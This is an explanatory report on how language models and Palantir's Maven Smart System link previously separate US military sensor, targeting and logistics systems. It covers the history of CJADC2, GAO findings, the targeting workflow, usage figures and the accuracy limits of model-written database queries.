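# Language models as a connecting layer between separate military systems

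## Why were military systems built apart, and what is meant to join them?

Armed forces use sensors to find things and effectors to act on them. A sensor is any device that collects information about its surroundings, such as a radar, a drone's camera or a receiver that picks up enemy radio traffic. An effector is anything that produces a military effect, such as a missile, a gun, a drone or a jammer. Command and control links the two. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit arm of Congress, defines it in *Defense Command and Control* (2025) as a commander's exercise of authority and direction over assigned forces to accomplish a mission. This includes choosing a target and matching a weapon to it.

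For decades the US military bought most of this equipment one system at a time, and it now owns many "stovepiped" systems, each with its own data, network and users, that exchange little with other systems except through people. Since 2019 the Defense Department has pursued a concept for connecting them, now called Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control (CJADC2). The most prominent product of that effort is the Maven Smart System, a platform built by Palantir that combines data on one map and is used for targeting, from detection to strike. It had more than 100,000 users by September 2026, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). Language models are starting to do some of the reading and translating between systems that people used to do.

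### How the separation came about

Much of the separation came from how the Pentagon buys equipment. The Army, Navy and Air Force write their own requirements and run their own acquisition programmes. According to GAO, the department in the past largely put each system's performance ahead of its compatibility with the rest. That was reasonable for an office that had to deliver a working radar, but it later caused problems for the headquarters that needed to combine the radar's data with everyone else's. Tight budgets still encourage separation, because a service may prefer to fund its own capabilities over joint ones.

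The equipment then made the division hard to undo. Many sensor platforms came with custom data formats, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. One system may store a position as latitude and longitude while another uses a military grid, and one may log when something was detected while another logs when it was reported. A Lockheed Martin executive quoted in The Watch's *Joint force, allies make progress on command and control modernization* (2026) said most US defence systems communicate in about a dozen "software languages", though the company was promoting a translation product at the time. Contractors' proprietary designs add to the difficulty. Outside software normally reaches a system's data through an application programming interface (API), and the government may struggle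 to connect anything new to a system whose API is proprietary.

Some of the separation is deliberate, to protect secrets. Command-and-control data tends to be highly classified because it often shows where forces are at that moment and could reveal how the military obtained it. Data at each classification level may have to stay on certain networks. Another label, NOFORN, bars sharing information with anyone outside the United States, and officials told GAO that one database with this label is critical to cooperation with Australia and Britain. The services can classify data, but that authority does not let them arrange its transfer from one classification to another, and officials blamed this gap for some of the longest delays in sharing. The Pentagon also cannot put Australian and Japanese data into one data-sharing environment if each country agrees to share its data with the United States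 but not with the other.

Safety and timing, which GAO does not discuss, also give engineers reasons to keep systems apart. A ship's defensive gun may have seconds to hit an incoming missile, so its radar and fire-control computer need a link with a short and predictable delay, while a spare-parts database can tolerate a delay of hours. Engineers test a weapon in a particular configuration to show that it will fire only when it should, and each new outside connection adds inputs that those tests may not have covered. Some stovepipes are therefore left over from budgeting and contracts, while others protect safety or timing, and it can be hard to tell them apart from outside.

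The separation was never total. For decades, ships and aircraft of different services have used standard radio datalinks to share the positions of the objects they track, but most other information had to go through a person.

### The analyst in the swivel chair

An analyst, usually in an operations centre, read data from several systems on several displays, assessed it and typed it into another system. GAO calls this the "swivel chair" process. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, described analysts "swiveling between eight disconnected screens" in his *Written Statement for the Record* (2026) to a House subcommittee. According to CSIS, some analysts worked from printouts collected from terminals in different places. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, the AI effort behind the present platform, said in an interview that people had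 spent about 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. His figures are an insider's impression rather than a measurement, but nobody seems to dispute that the work was slow.

Separate systems also made planning harder. Officials at US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, told GAO that planners used to collect information separately from operations and logistics staff, then combine it in documents and slide decks to see whether a plan was feasible. After the Pentagon's digital and AI office joined two large data systems, planners could see likely supply problems and change the plan immediately.

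The swivel chair, with an analyst copying data by hand from one system to another, also gave some protection that nobody had designed. If a fault in a radar's software puts an aircraft forty kilometres from its true position, the error stays on one screen until an analyst copies it, and the analyst may notice that it disagrees with the next screen or telephone the radar's crew. Malicious code on the radar's network cannot reach another network through someone typing a grid reference. An analyst with access to two classified networks can also judge what may pass from one to the other. The delay helps a little too, because it leaves time for a correction to arrive.

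The analyst who retyped data was both a barrier between systems and an unreliable check on what crossed between them. Tired people transpose digits and copy plausible mistakes as faithfully as correct reports, and a correct warning can't protect anyone while it waits to be retyped. GAO's audit says the manual step slows work and limits its scale, but does not examine how many errors analysts caught or introduced, so it doesn't show how much protection would be lost by removing the step.

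### Software that can do the reading

The swivel-chair job is largely reading one system's output and restating it in another's terms, which language models are good at. A language model is an AI model that is trained on large amounts of text and can read and write ordinary language and code. Militaries adopted computer-vision models earlier, but developers often train those for one task, such as finding vehicles in drone footage.

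On its own, a language model only produces text. It reaches other programs through tool calls, which are structured requests to query or operate them. Suppose an officer asks which fuel depots near a certain brigade are running low. The model writes a request that specifies the logistics database, the area and the stock level to look for. Ordinary software checks the request's format and sends it to the database, which returns rows that the model turns into a sentence. The officer doesn't see the database or need to know how to search it.

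An agent is a language model that pursues a task over several steps by making tool calls. Given the same shortage, an agent might look up the nearest full depot, check road conditions, and draft a transport order, choosing each step based on the result of the last. How much it can do depends on which tools its operators have connected and whether a person must approve the calls. The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy includes a project called Agent Network, which, according to Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026), aims to embed agents in command-and-control systems such as Maven.

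### From network-centric warfare to CJADC2

The wish to join military systems is much older than the technology now doing it. In January 1998, the US Naval Institute's magazine *Proceedings* published *Network Centric Warfare*, an article on the Navy's idea of that name by a vice admiral and a civilian co-author (Cebrowski and Garstka, 1998). It proposed gaining military advantage by linking forces through information networks. Hammes, a Marine colonel, was unconvinced and replied in the same magazine with *War Isn’t A Rational Business*. Hammes read the article as promising total battlefield dominance to whoever owned such networks, and pointed out that it drew support from studies of businesses.

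The idea caught on anyway. Alberts, Garstka and Stein wrote a book about it, *Network Centric Warfare*, and in January 2005 the Pentagon's Office of Force Transformation published a document on putting it into practice. The Army War College's *Network Centric Warfare* treats that document as the standard statement of the theory at that time. The early accounts left much of the engineering undecided, including whether everyone would belong to one network or separate networks would link up as needed. Practice lagged behind the theory. In 2006 GAO judged the Pentagon's management poorly suited to building the Global Information Grid, a department-wide network of that period, and GAO's 2025 report says the department's attempts to connect systems or unify networks have often failed.

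In 2019 the Pentagon set out the goals of a new effort called Joint All-Domain Command and Control, or JADC2. "Joint" means it covers more than one service, and "all-domain" means land, sea, air, space and cyberspace. Officials worried that most units lacked the data to find and act quickly on large numbers of targets, and that the services were still developing their own systems without enough thought for sharing. A team from the Joint Staff, the services and the operational commands began coordinating the work in January 2020. In 2023 the Pentagon added "Combined" to the name, the military word for operations with allies. The deputy head of its digital and AI office said the extra letter was a signal about fighting alongside partners (Demarest, 2023, *Why ‘JADC2′ needs yet another ‘C,’ according to Pentagon officials*).

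CJADC2 is a concept rather than a system, and it is supposed to guide what the services and commands buy and how they modernise what they already have. The Pentagon first promoted it as connecting "every sensor-to-every shooter", a phrase that a senior Air Force official told GAO people now largely regard as unrealistic and unhelpful. In October 2024 the cross-functional team settled on a more modest list of twelve functions covering awareness of the situation, planning, direction of forces, and operations with allies. The Pentagon had by then already announced a "minimum viable" CJADC2, which grew out of a series of data-sharing experiments (Demarest, 2024, *Pentagon achieves ‘minimum viable’ version of CJADC2, Hicks says*). The significance of that announcement is hard to judge because, according to the team's own briefings, CJADC2 has no single defined end-state, which leaves little to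 measure a minimum against.

### The 2025 audit and what followed

In April 2025, GAO's main complaint was that the Pentagon, six years into CJADC2, had no framework to guide spending or track progress, although it had requested over $1.4 billion for the work in fiscal 2025. Each service was running its own project largely in isolation: Project Convergence in the Army, Project Overmatch in the Navy and the Advanced Battle Management System in the Air Force. The combatant commands, the eleven headquarters that run US operations by region or function, were also working largely in isolation. GAO lists separate data-sharing efforts at eight of them, and officials at several could not explain how their work fitted CJADC2.

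GAO found successful experiments but little sharing of the lessons from them. It also found obstacles that nobody was responsible for removing. Restrictive classification was a significant one, and CJADC2's leaders told GAO that fixing such problems was outside their remit. Officials from several organisations also worried that relying on one company's software for key functions would leave the Pentagon unable to change supplier without great expense. GAO recommended that the Pentagon set up a framework, share the lessons, and address the obstacles. The Pentagon accepted the last two recommendations and partly accepted the first, arguing that its existing process for managing groups of related programmes would meet the need as it matured. GAO's page for the report lists all three as open.

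Since then the Pentagon has moved towards central control, mostly through Maven. On 9 March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that Maven become a programme of record, meaning a formal acquisition programme with its own budget line, by the end of September. DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026) reports that his memo also called for a plan to speed up CJADC2, which was to consider a single manager for the whole effort and a "potential CJADC2 Program Office" as Maven's permanent home. A related proposal, reported in DefenseScoop's *DOD maps out plan for new enterprise command-and-control program office, C2 suite*, would merge Maven with a system for moving data to and from units in the field. The Pentagon created a similar office for acquisition and integration when the concept was still called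 JADC2, after criticism from Congress, according to Shephard Media's *Congressional criticism prompts creation of new office to oversee JADC2*. The services' parallel projects remained a problem even after that office was created.

A central office would address GAO's complaint that no one is accountable, but people who know the programme see drawbacks. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told DefenseScoop that Maven had grown so fast because it had very little structure, and she wondered whether formal status would stifle it. A former senior defence official favoured a single manager but warned that making Maven the platform for all command and control would lock the department into Palantir for a decade.

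Funding has grown faster than organisational progress. The budget line that pays for Maven licences and related engineering was to receive about $103 million in fiscal 2025 and $240 million in fiscal 2026. For fiscal 2027 the Pentagon asked for more than $2 billion to move from "fragmented deployments" to a fully supported joint system, according to budget papers quoted in DefenseScoop's *DOD wants more than $2B in fiscal 2027* (2026). Maven had a new director by August 2026, but the organisational question was still open. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director in fresh push* (2026) reports that an official said only that the department was continuing "to evaluate programmatic options", and did not clarify how far integration across the commands had progressed.

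Some consolidation is happening at lower levels. In October 2025, the Air Force set up an office to lead the Joint Fires Network, a targeting network that began as a prototype for the Indo-Pacific Command (AFLCMC, *C3BM takes lead on Joint Fires Network*, 2026). The Defense Information Systems Agency has until the end of fiscal 2028 to move the combatant commands' common-use IT, both unclassified and secret, to a departmental network called DoDNet (Harper, *DISA issues additional notice to industry for massive migration of combatant commands*, 2026). But the services still buy their own systems. In October 2026, Anduril won a five-year Army contract, worth as much as $1.8 billion, to extend Next Generation Command and Control, the Army's own shared battlefield data layer, which runs on Anduril's software (Lawrence, *Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over five years*, 2026).

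## How does the Maven Smart System carry information from sensor to weapon?

Project Maven began in 2017 as an effort to help analysts who were spending sixteen-hour days watching drone video. Engineers trained computer-vision models to pick out cars and people for them. The models worked, but an exercise with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps showed that they sped up only one job in a long chain. Flecto's *Multi-Domain AI*, a transcript of a talk that Cameron Stanley gave at a Palantir conference in March 2026, describes detections arriving in an operations centre that ran on whiteboards, static pictures and PowerPoint slides. "The real issue is workflow," Stanley said. The current platform covers the whole chain, from the first detection to the check on damage afterwards.

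### Translating every source into one model

Maven runs on Palantir's general-purpose software, which an airline might use to track flights and crews. The software centres on a common data model, which Palantir calls an ontology. This is a shared set of object types, links and permitted actions into which the platform translates each source. According to Palantir, engineers set it up by mapping existing data sources into objects, properties and links. Two radars that record positions in different ways then both produce the same type of object, with a location, a time and a source in the same format. A link can connect that object to the enemy unit it probably belongs to.

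Palantir's *The Ontology system* compares objects to nouns and actions to verbs. Its *Action types* defines an action as a single transaction that changes one or more objects. The software can check that the user has the authority to make the change, and the new value then appears in every application that uses the object. In the company's example, a personnel officer changes an employee's role, and the software also notifies the old and new managers. When an analyst in Maven marks a detection as a target, the same mechanism shows the change to everyone with access, whereas previously someone had to retype it into each separate system.

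It is harder to tell whether such a change ever gets back to the original system. In Palantir's training document *Writeback Overview*, "writeback" means saving users' edits in the platform's own datasets, which leaves the source system unchanged. But *The Ontology system* also describes updates that go out to "operational and edge systems in real time", so a customer can build connections that do change the source. A mistaken edit saved only in the platform misleads people who are looking at Maven, while one that changes the source also reaches people who are looking at the older system and may think they have an independent check.

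### One detection, step by step

When a drone films a missile launcher on a road, Maven takes in the video along with many other feeds, including satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and written reports. At US Central Command it drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, as cited by CSIS. Industry sources told CSIS that the number had since risen significantly. Data at this step flow mostly from sensors into Maven, but a request for new images sends an instruction out to a collection system. *Target Workbench* (2023), a brochure for Palantir's targeting application, describes an example workflow that starts with users ordering images from commercial satellites.

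A computer-vision model then draws a box around the launcher and labels it, sometimes incorrectly. *Maven, a system that analyzes satellite data to identify targets* reports that in older tests Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts of the 18th Airborne Corps. Developers have since replaced the models, so these figures are a poor guide to present accuracy, but the Pentagon has published no newer ones for comparison.

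The next step is data fusion, which combines reports from several sources into one estimate of what is where. Hvylya's *Palantir's Maven System Plans Iraq-Scale Operations With a Fraction of the Staff*, a Ukrainian summary of reporting by *The Economist*, gives an example in which an Iranian mentions on Telegram that a missile launcher has passed the house, and Maven matches the message with satellite data showing emissions from military radios nearby. Neither report would justify much on its own. Maven reads both from their sources and creates a new object, which appears on the map. What each user sees depends on role and clearance. Getting satellite data through Maven was a large change for the Army staff who coordinate artillery and air strikes, because they had no easy access to it without the software, according to Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*.

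A person now has to decide whether the label is right and whether the object should become a target. In Stanley's demonstration, the operator right-clicks the vehicle and chooses "Nominate to board". The board shows each target as a card that moves through columns, from nomination to pairing with a weapon, execution and damage assessment. Palantir's brochure describes several safeguards attached to the card: administrators set which approvals a sensitive target needs, and the application logs each change to the target, can show protected sites from the no-strike list, and can warn when intelligence is going out of date.

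*TM-40B — Maven Smart System (MSS)* (2026), an unofficial draft training manual that carries the name of US Army Europe and Africa (USAREUR-AF), outlines who does what at this step. Any authorised user can nominate a target, artillery officers validate it, and the officer coordinating fires approves changes to the priority list. Staff used to keep that list on slides. In the draft, the live version in Maven replaces the slides as the authoritative record, and people write directly into it.

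Maven then ranks possible weapons for the target using the position, readiness and ammunition of friendly units, information that operations and logistics staff used to hold. The criteria visible in the demonstration were time to target, distance, fuel, munitions and "AGM match", which probably refers to the attack guidance matrix, a commander's table of which weapons to use on which kinds of target. Users can weight each criterion and set the ranking to update continuously. The top match on screen was a unit called STRYKER1 with a heavy machine gun, 4 minutes and 23 seconds from the target. Under the draft manual, units need to update their positions and ammunition only once a day unless something happens, so even a continuously updated ranking may use the previous day's ammunition count.

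After the strike, a person or a model examines new images and fills in a damage panel. The panel in the demonstration showed more than 95 per cent for "destroyed" and the same for "no collateral damage". Those percentages express confidence in a judgement about one target, but a viewer could easily mistake them for a measured success rate. The assessment goes into the target's record in Maven, feeds the next round of targeting, and can lead directly to another strike. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that Maven can review damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes.

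### Who sends the order to fire?

CSIS describes a user ordering the strike from the same screen. The next step depends on the weapon, and the accounts differ on how much Maven does itself.

For Army artillery, the draft manual says that Maven "does not execute fires". A separate system called AFATDS works out how to aim the gun and processes the fire mission, and Maven receives and displays its data. Maven also shows what air-defence systems are tracking and engaging, but those systems remain authoritative. The manual warns that staff who clear artillery to fire using an out-of-date boundary in Maven, without checking with whoever set it, may kill people on their own side. The U.S. Army article *Army's developing Artillery Execution Suite completes first end-to-end fires thread* supports the manual's account that a system other than Maven sends the fire mission. Until the 2025 test it describes,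 AFATDS was the only tool that could send a real fire mission to guns and rocket launchers. In the test, a mission passed from a joint targeting program through AFATDS to a newer application, which sent it to a launcher for a practice run without a rocket.

Maven can still supply the information that the launcher's crew acts on. In a recent exercise, a rocket-artillery unit received targeting data through Maven while it practised loading a launcher onto a transport aircraft, according to the Department of War, as the Pentagon now calls itself. But in the Army's arrangement, targeting data go through a second system and its operators before they become a fire mission.

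Palantir's representatives describe a shorter path. *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting* (Rozouvan, 2026), an article for the defence publication Janes, reports that parts of the software can be automated to the point where a person approves a target and the system connects everything from sensor to effector. In one example, the platform sends a message over Link 16, a military radio datalink, to an aircraft's fire-control computer, and the pilot only has to confirm the engagement by releasing the missile. In trials, a soldier on the ground approved and passed on targeting information from a phone or tablet. Polly Scully, who leads Palantir's British defence business, told Janes that a human stays in the loop but that the software can adapt to how much a military wants to automate targeting, within the law.

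Both accounts could be correct, since the draft manual concerns artillery and air defence in one Army command and the Link 16 example concerns an aircraft. Palantir has an interest in presenting its product as capable, and its representatives did not name the European militaries they described as further along than others. The example still matters to the question of joined systems because a datalink message to a fire-control computer writes data into a weapon. No one has to retype the coordinates at the point where an error does the most damage. The pilot may still refuse, but has little information beyond what the same platform has sent.

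### How large has it become?

Official counts of Maven's users can look inconsistent. *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024) reported a contract that would extend Maven to thousands of users at five combatant commands. CSIS gives more than 20,000 users for May 2025 and about 80,000 a year later. Stanley told Congress on 14 May 2026 that Maven had over 50,000 users. Harper reports that in September James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary for research and engineering, said the number had been about 50,000 in January and had since passed 100,000.

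Most of these figures are consistent. CSIS projected the 80,000 by applying Palantir's claim that the user base doubles every six months to the 2025 figure. The same rate gives almost exactly 50,000 for January 2026, as Mazol said. Stanley's "over 50 thousand" in May is true if the real number was 80,000, and was probably an old figure. His claim in the same statement that users had increased fourfold is harder to explain, unless he was measuring from an earlier date or counting only part of the platform.

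None of the officials said whether a "user" is someone with an account or someone who logs in, and the difference could be large. About 5,500 Marines used Maven in the month before an August 2026 training summit, according to *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026). From 1 October, a new licence allowed everyone in the service's commands, including the reserves, to get an account, so the number of accounts could jump without any change in use. Activity did grow quickly during the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026. In Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* (2026), a Pentagon spokesperson put the month-to-month rise at 38 per cent on unclassified networks and 89 per cent on classified ones. Peak daily use of language models, measured in the word fragments they process, rose about forty-five-fold. The Pentagon declined to give specific examples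 of what this activity had produced in the war.

The number of systems that Maven has replaced is also imprecise. Stanley said "eight or nine" in March, eight in May, and "six, eight, ten" in September, the last in Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*. He was presumably describing the systems a typical targeting team used, which varied from one headquarters to another. Many of those systems still exist, since Maven reads from them.

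### A thousand targets in a day

The best-known figures come from the same war, which the Pentagon calls Operation Epic Fury. American forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS calls ten times what was possible before the platform. Officials reported more than 2,000 in the first 96 hours, and the White House counted more than 13,000 over 38 days, or roughly 340 a day, about a third of the first day's total. Planners normally prepare many targets before a war starts, so the first day's total probably reflects months of preparation as well as the software's speed.

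The count is evidence that the forces could process and strike many targets, but not that they chose the right ones. The White House listed more than 2,000 command-and-control targets, 1,500 air-defence targets and 1,450 industrial ones, and said that all 13,000 were legitimate. Klare points out that news organisations reported the destruction of civilian buildings. On the first day, an American missile hit a girls' school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. Officials attributed the strike to human error and outdated maps. A strike like that is counted in the same way as a strike on a radar. To judge accuracy, an outsider would need to know what share of strikes hit what the planners thought was there, and how that share compares with wars fought with separate systems.

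### Twenty people against two thousand

The most quoted evidence of Maven's efficiency comes from Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises that the 18th Airborne Corps started in 2020 in the basement of its headquarters. Participants practise the whole targeting process: finding possible targets, filtering out those they may not lawfully attack, assigning the rest to units and firing. Each round starts with simple simulations and ends with live fire at practice targets. The developers worked in 90-day cycles timed to the exercises, so soldiers tried new features soon after the engineers wrote them.

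Probasco reports that the corps matched the performance of the time-critical targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which many regard as the most efficient in American military history. The corps used about 20 people, compared with more than 2,000 in the earlier cell. If the comparison holds, the corps needed about one-hundredth of the staff to do the same work.

The study behind the comparison was about how the Army managed to develop the software and was not designed to test the software's effect. Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024 and watched one interim exercise. The report does not define "performance" in the comparison, partly because the details of a system in use are sensitive. The settings also differed, because the Iraq cell worked against an enemy who moved and hid, in a war that lasted weeks, while the corps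 fired at practice targets it had set up itself. It is unclear whether the 20 includes the engineers who maintained the feeds or the analysts elsewhere who had prepared the data. Colonel Joe O'Callaghan, who led the work at the corps, later made a smaller claim on a podcast, according to Hvylya. He said staff using Maven could plan a war as large as the one in Iraq with a tenth of the people. The two ratios don't contradict each other, since planning a war and running a targeting cell are different jobs, but the gap between them is a reason not to treat a hundredfold difference as a general rule.

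According to the interviews, operators noticed when algorithms lost accuracy, for example in changing weather, and sometimes switched them off. These operators were experienced soldiers working beside developers, so it is unclear whether 100,000 users would notice as readily.

At the first Scarlet Dragon, an algorithm found an inflatable tank in satellite images of an Army base, and the system passed its location to a Marine missile unit, which hit it. The "digital target pass" took 743 minutes. By 2024 it took less than one minute, according to General John Cogbill in Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*. MeriTalk (2024) quotes Cogbill explaining that such a pass takes in data, runs AI on it to find possible targets and sends them digitally to a shooter. Much of the time saved must come from replacing slow handovers between people and systems, which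 is what Maven is for. However, an inflatable tank in the open is an easy target, and the time is a poor guide to how long a careful officer needs to decide on a hard one.

Stanley has given three different starting points for the speed-up. At the Palantir conference, he said the demonstrated workflow used to take hours. In his statement to Congress, he described targeting timelines shrinking "from days into seconds" and the time needed to synchronise targeting in Central Command's region falling from weeks to hours. These may well be three separate tasks, but he did not describe how anyone had timed them. All the published speed figures come from Palantir or from officials who run or used the programme, all of whom have a stake in it. Their claim that the work has become faster is believable, but no independent published figure shows by how much.

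### Beyond targeting, and beyond the United States

By March 2026 every combatant command was using Maven, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). It has since been extended to work that has little to do with choosing targets. Stanley told Defense One that the Pentagon was adding data on force readiness, supply chains and budgets. One reason was that officials had found during the war that they needed a better way to plan operations against a 90-day picture of their munitions. The Marine Corps now files its situation reports through a Maven application, which replaced a manual process. The Coast Guard also plans to adopt Maven, Harper reported in November in *Coast Guard’s updated Force Design plan includes Maven Smart System* (2026).

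Officials also speak most openly about two-way data sharing when they discuss logistics. Stanley's statement describes such sharing with GATES, which the military uses to manage air cargo, and TRAC2ES, which it uses to move patients. That connection is part of the War Data Platform, a companion system from the same office. In September, Stanley said that the department was "really good" at tactical uses but not at understanding its whole data architecture or connecting its supply chain all the way back to the factory.

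NATO bought its own version in 2025. The purchase took six months and had no competing bidders, and an alliance representative told Janes (2025) that nine member countries were already using Maven in real operations. NATO's Joint Warfare Centre's *The Joint Warfare Centre Trains to Integrate Maven Smart System* (2025) calls it the alliance's first AI-enabled command-and-control system for warfighting. An eight-person team was responsible for introducing it, according to AFCEA's *NATO’s ‘Digital Lethality Branch’ Breaks Records in Drive for Alliance-Wide Interoperability*. Rozouvan (2026), in *NATO's JFC Norfolk to receive Palantir's Maven Smart System*, reported that the headquarters in Norfolk, Virginia, was due to receive the software in spring 2026. In November Poland signed its own contract (Adamowski, 2026, *Poland picks Palantir’s Maven to power military decision-making with AI*). Allies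 who share a platform can exchange data far more easily than the GAO's auditors found them doing in 2025, but they also come to depend on the same supplier and data model.

Ukraine's Delta system, which volunteers started and the defence ministry now runs, puts drone video, satellite images and informants' reports on one map that soldiers open in a web browser. The government formally approved it for military use in February 2023. Ukrainian gunners have long calculated and directed their fire in a separate application called Kropyva, so for much of the war the shared map was less directly connected to the weapon than in Palantir's Link 16 example. China's nearest known counterpart is the Integrated Command Platform, which its armed forces have been introducing since the 2010s so that the services can exchange information. The Pentagon's yearly reports on the Chinese military also describe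 a concept called multi-domain precision warfare, in which AI would help find weak points in an opponent's forces and direct strikes at them. Much less is public about the software than about this concept, and outsiders cannot trace a detection through the Chinese system as they can through Maven in Palantir's demonstrations.

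## What does the language model add, and how universal a connector is it?

Ordinary software makes most of the connections between systems in Maven. For each radar feed or supply database, engineers write a data adapter, a program that follows fixed rules to convert one system's output into the format another uses. An adapter for map coordinates always converts a given military grid reference to the same latitude and longitude, usually in under a millisecond. But an adapter may fail if its source changes in a way its programmers did not foresee, and each new source needs a new adapter.

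The language model works on top of this layer. Palantir's *Foundry platform summary for LLMs* (2026) describes the company's general platform, which separates source data from the objects of the common data model and supplies language models through a third product, the Artificial Intelligence Platform (AIP). The model works mainly with those objects, turning questions into database queries and calling several tools in sequence. It can also read reports and orders that no adapter could parse, and help engineers match the fields of databases that were not designed to work together.

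### A question about fuel

Suppose a staff officer selects a bridge on the map and asks aloud, "Which units near this bridge are short of fuel?" The answer lies in three systems: a terrain database, a tracker of friendly units and a logistics database. This example is invented, but Maven already held readiness reports from friendly units in 2025, according to Breaking Defense (2025).

Speech-recognition software turns the officer's words into text. The language model receives the text along with a list of the tools it may call and a short description of each, such as "returns units within a given distance of a point". It first calls the terrain database, which returns the bridge's coordinates. It then sends those coordinates and a search distance to the unit tracker, which returns a list of units. After getting those units' fuel levels from the logistics database, the model writes a sentence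 naming the ones without enough fuel. A programmer could have built a button that did the same thing, but only by anticipating the question. The model can use the same three tools when another officer asks which units near the bridge have the most fuel to spare.

The databases store kilometres and litres, while the officer asked about "near" and "short". Unless someone has defined those words, the model has to guess what they mean. In an example with three battalions, the first is 4 kilometres from the bridge with 60 per cent of its fuel, the second is 8 kilometres away with 30 per cent, and the third is 3 kilometres away with 45 per cent. If "near" means within 5 kilometres and "short" means below half, only the third battalion qualifies. If "near" means within 10 kilometres, the second does too. But if "short" means too little for tomorrow's move, the first battalion may be the only one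 that is short, because it has the furthest to drive. None of the three databases contains tomorrow's plan. "Near" may also depend on more than distance, since a unit 3 kilometres away on the far bank may be an hour away by road if the bridge is down.

Each of these answers would look reasonable, and the officer could not tell which definition the model had used unless the answer stated it. The model can ask what the officer meant, though this takes some time. Alternatively, a logistics officer can define a shortage once, in ordinary code, and let the model call that code as a tool. A description of Palantir's ontology published by Microsoft recommends this general approach of using fixed calculations where the result has to be consistent. The model then only has to recognise that "short of fuel" and "running dry" both refer to the logistics officer's definition.

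The systems may also identify the same battalion differently, for instance by radio call sign in the tracker and administrative code in the logistics database. If engineers have linked the two in the common data model, the third call is straightforward. If they haven't, the language model has to match them itself, and it may attach one battalion's fuel data to another's position.

### Maven's language-model tools

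CSIS, drawing on unpublished Palantir documents, names three tools that give Maven's users access to a language model. Maven Threads lets them upload documents and run their own analyses on them. Maven Agent Studio provides interactive assistants equipped with an organisation's own information and tools, and a user could ask one of these the fuel question. Maven Logic is a no-code tool for building, testing and releasing functions that use a language model. A logistics section could use it to turn the fuel question into a function that colleagues run every morning.

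Palantir also showed how the adapters and the model divide the work in an example from March 2026. A conventional integration brought objects detected by another company's AI into Maven, and users could then ask AIP agents about them in ordinary language. Another Maven feature helps staff decide what intelligence they may release to allies, and includes a library of disclosure policy that a language model helps them use. NATO's version of Maven has language models too. Vice Admiral James Morley, deputy commander of NATO's Norfolk headquarters, told Rozouvan that the alliance was "at the foothills" of understanding the software and needed to be careful about how it put data in and took it out.

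A language model and a tool have to agree on the form of a request. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic released in 2024, specifies how a program lists its tools for a model and how the two exchange requests and replies. Each tool is listed with a name, a written description and the inputs it accepts. Any model that supports MCP can then use the tool, so engineers build fewer separate connections. *α³-Bench* (2026), a test of language models that control simulated drones, uses MCP to connect the controller to sensing, navigation and configuration services.

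Long lists of tools are a problem because the model has to process every description before it starts work. In June, Palantir (2026) addressed this by letting its MCP software start by showing the agent a single tool, which it uses to search for others as needed. The announcement concerns the general platform and does not mention Maven. Language model companies also use different interfaces, and *LLM-Rosetta* (2026) describes software that translates between those interfaces through a shared intermediate format, much as a common data model does for radars.

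MCP standardizes the format of the exchange, but whoever writes the tool descriptions has to define what the data means. A tool described as "returns fuel status" might return litres, gallons or a percentage of capacity, and if the description doesn't specify which, the model's interpretation is still a guess.

### How often are the queries right?

Where no ready-made tool exists, the model can write the database query itself, usually in SQL, the standard language for such queries. To do this, it reads the names and descriptions of the tables and columns and works out which correspond to the words in the question. Many systems then run the query and revise it if the database returns an error.

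Researchers measure this skill with collections of questions paired with queries labelled correct, but many of those queries are wrong. In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin and Zhu (2026) audited two widely used collections, using an AI reviewer to flag problems and human experts to make the final decisions. They found faults, including ambiguous questions and bad queries, in 52.8 per cent of the examples they checked in one collection and 62.8 per cent in the other.

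One of the faulty examples, which resembles the fuel question, asks for the weather within 5 kilometres of latitude 26.75 and longitude 51.5, a point in the Persian Gulf north of Qatar. The people who wrote the answer entered the latitude first, but the database function expects longitude first, so the query searches north-western Ukraine. The database reports no error because both are real places. In another example, the question concerns pupils in grades 1 to 12, but the answer uses a column that also counts kindergarten. As with "short of fuel", the column almost matches the words in the question.

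To see how much the faults distorted scores, the team corrected 100 questions and retested 16 open-source systems. CHESS, the best system on the corrected set, scored 62 per cent before the corrections and 81 per cent after. It still got about one question in five wrong, though with only 100 questions the true error rate could be several points higher or lower. Language models have improved since the tested systems were built, so the error rate is probably lower now. The study gives no score for human analysts on the same questions, but the errors in the answer keys suggest that people make plenty of these mistakes too.

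Running the query catches only some of the errors. A misspelt column name produces an error message that the model can act on, but a wrong radius produces a list of units and no error message. *AgriWorld* (2026), a set of tools for questions about farmland, has the model write code, run it and refine the analysis based on the result. Its designers chose this approach because a model working in text alone cannot dependably catch subtle errors in matching locations, choosing time periods or converting units. All three could occur in the fuel question. For example, a position may be a minute old and a fuel report a day old.

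### Matching fields between databases

Joining two databases starts with working out which parts of them mean the same thing. Computer scientists call this schema matching, because a schema describes how a database is organised. Doing it by hand is slow and error-prone, according to *Schemora* (2025). For example, one supply database might have a column called "POL_OH" and another "fuel_on_hand_litres". Software that compares spelling and structure would find little in common between them, but POL is a military abbreviation for petroleum, oil and lubricants, and a language model's training text probably included both terms.

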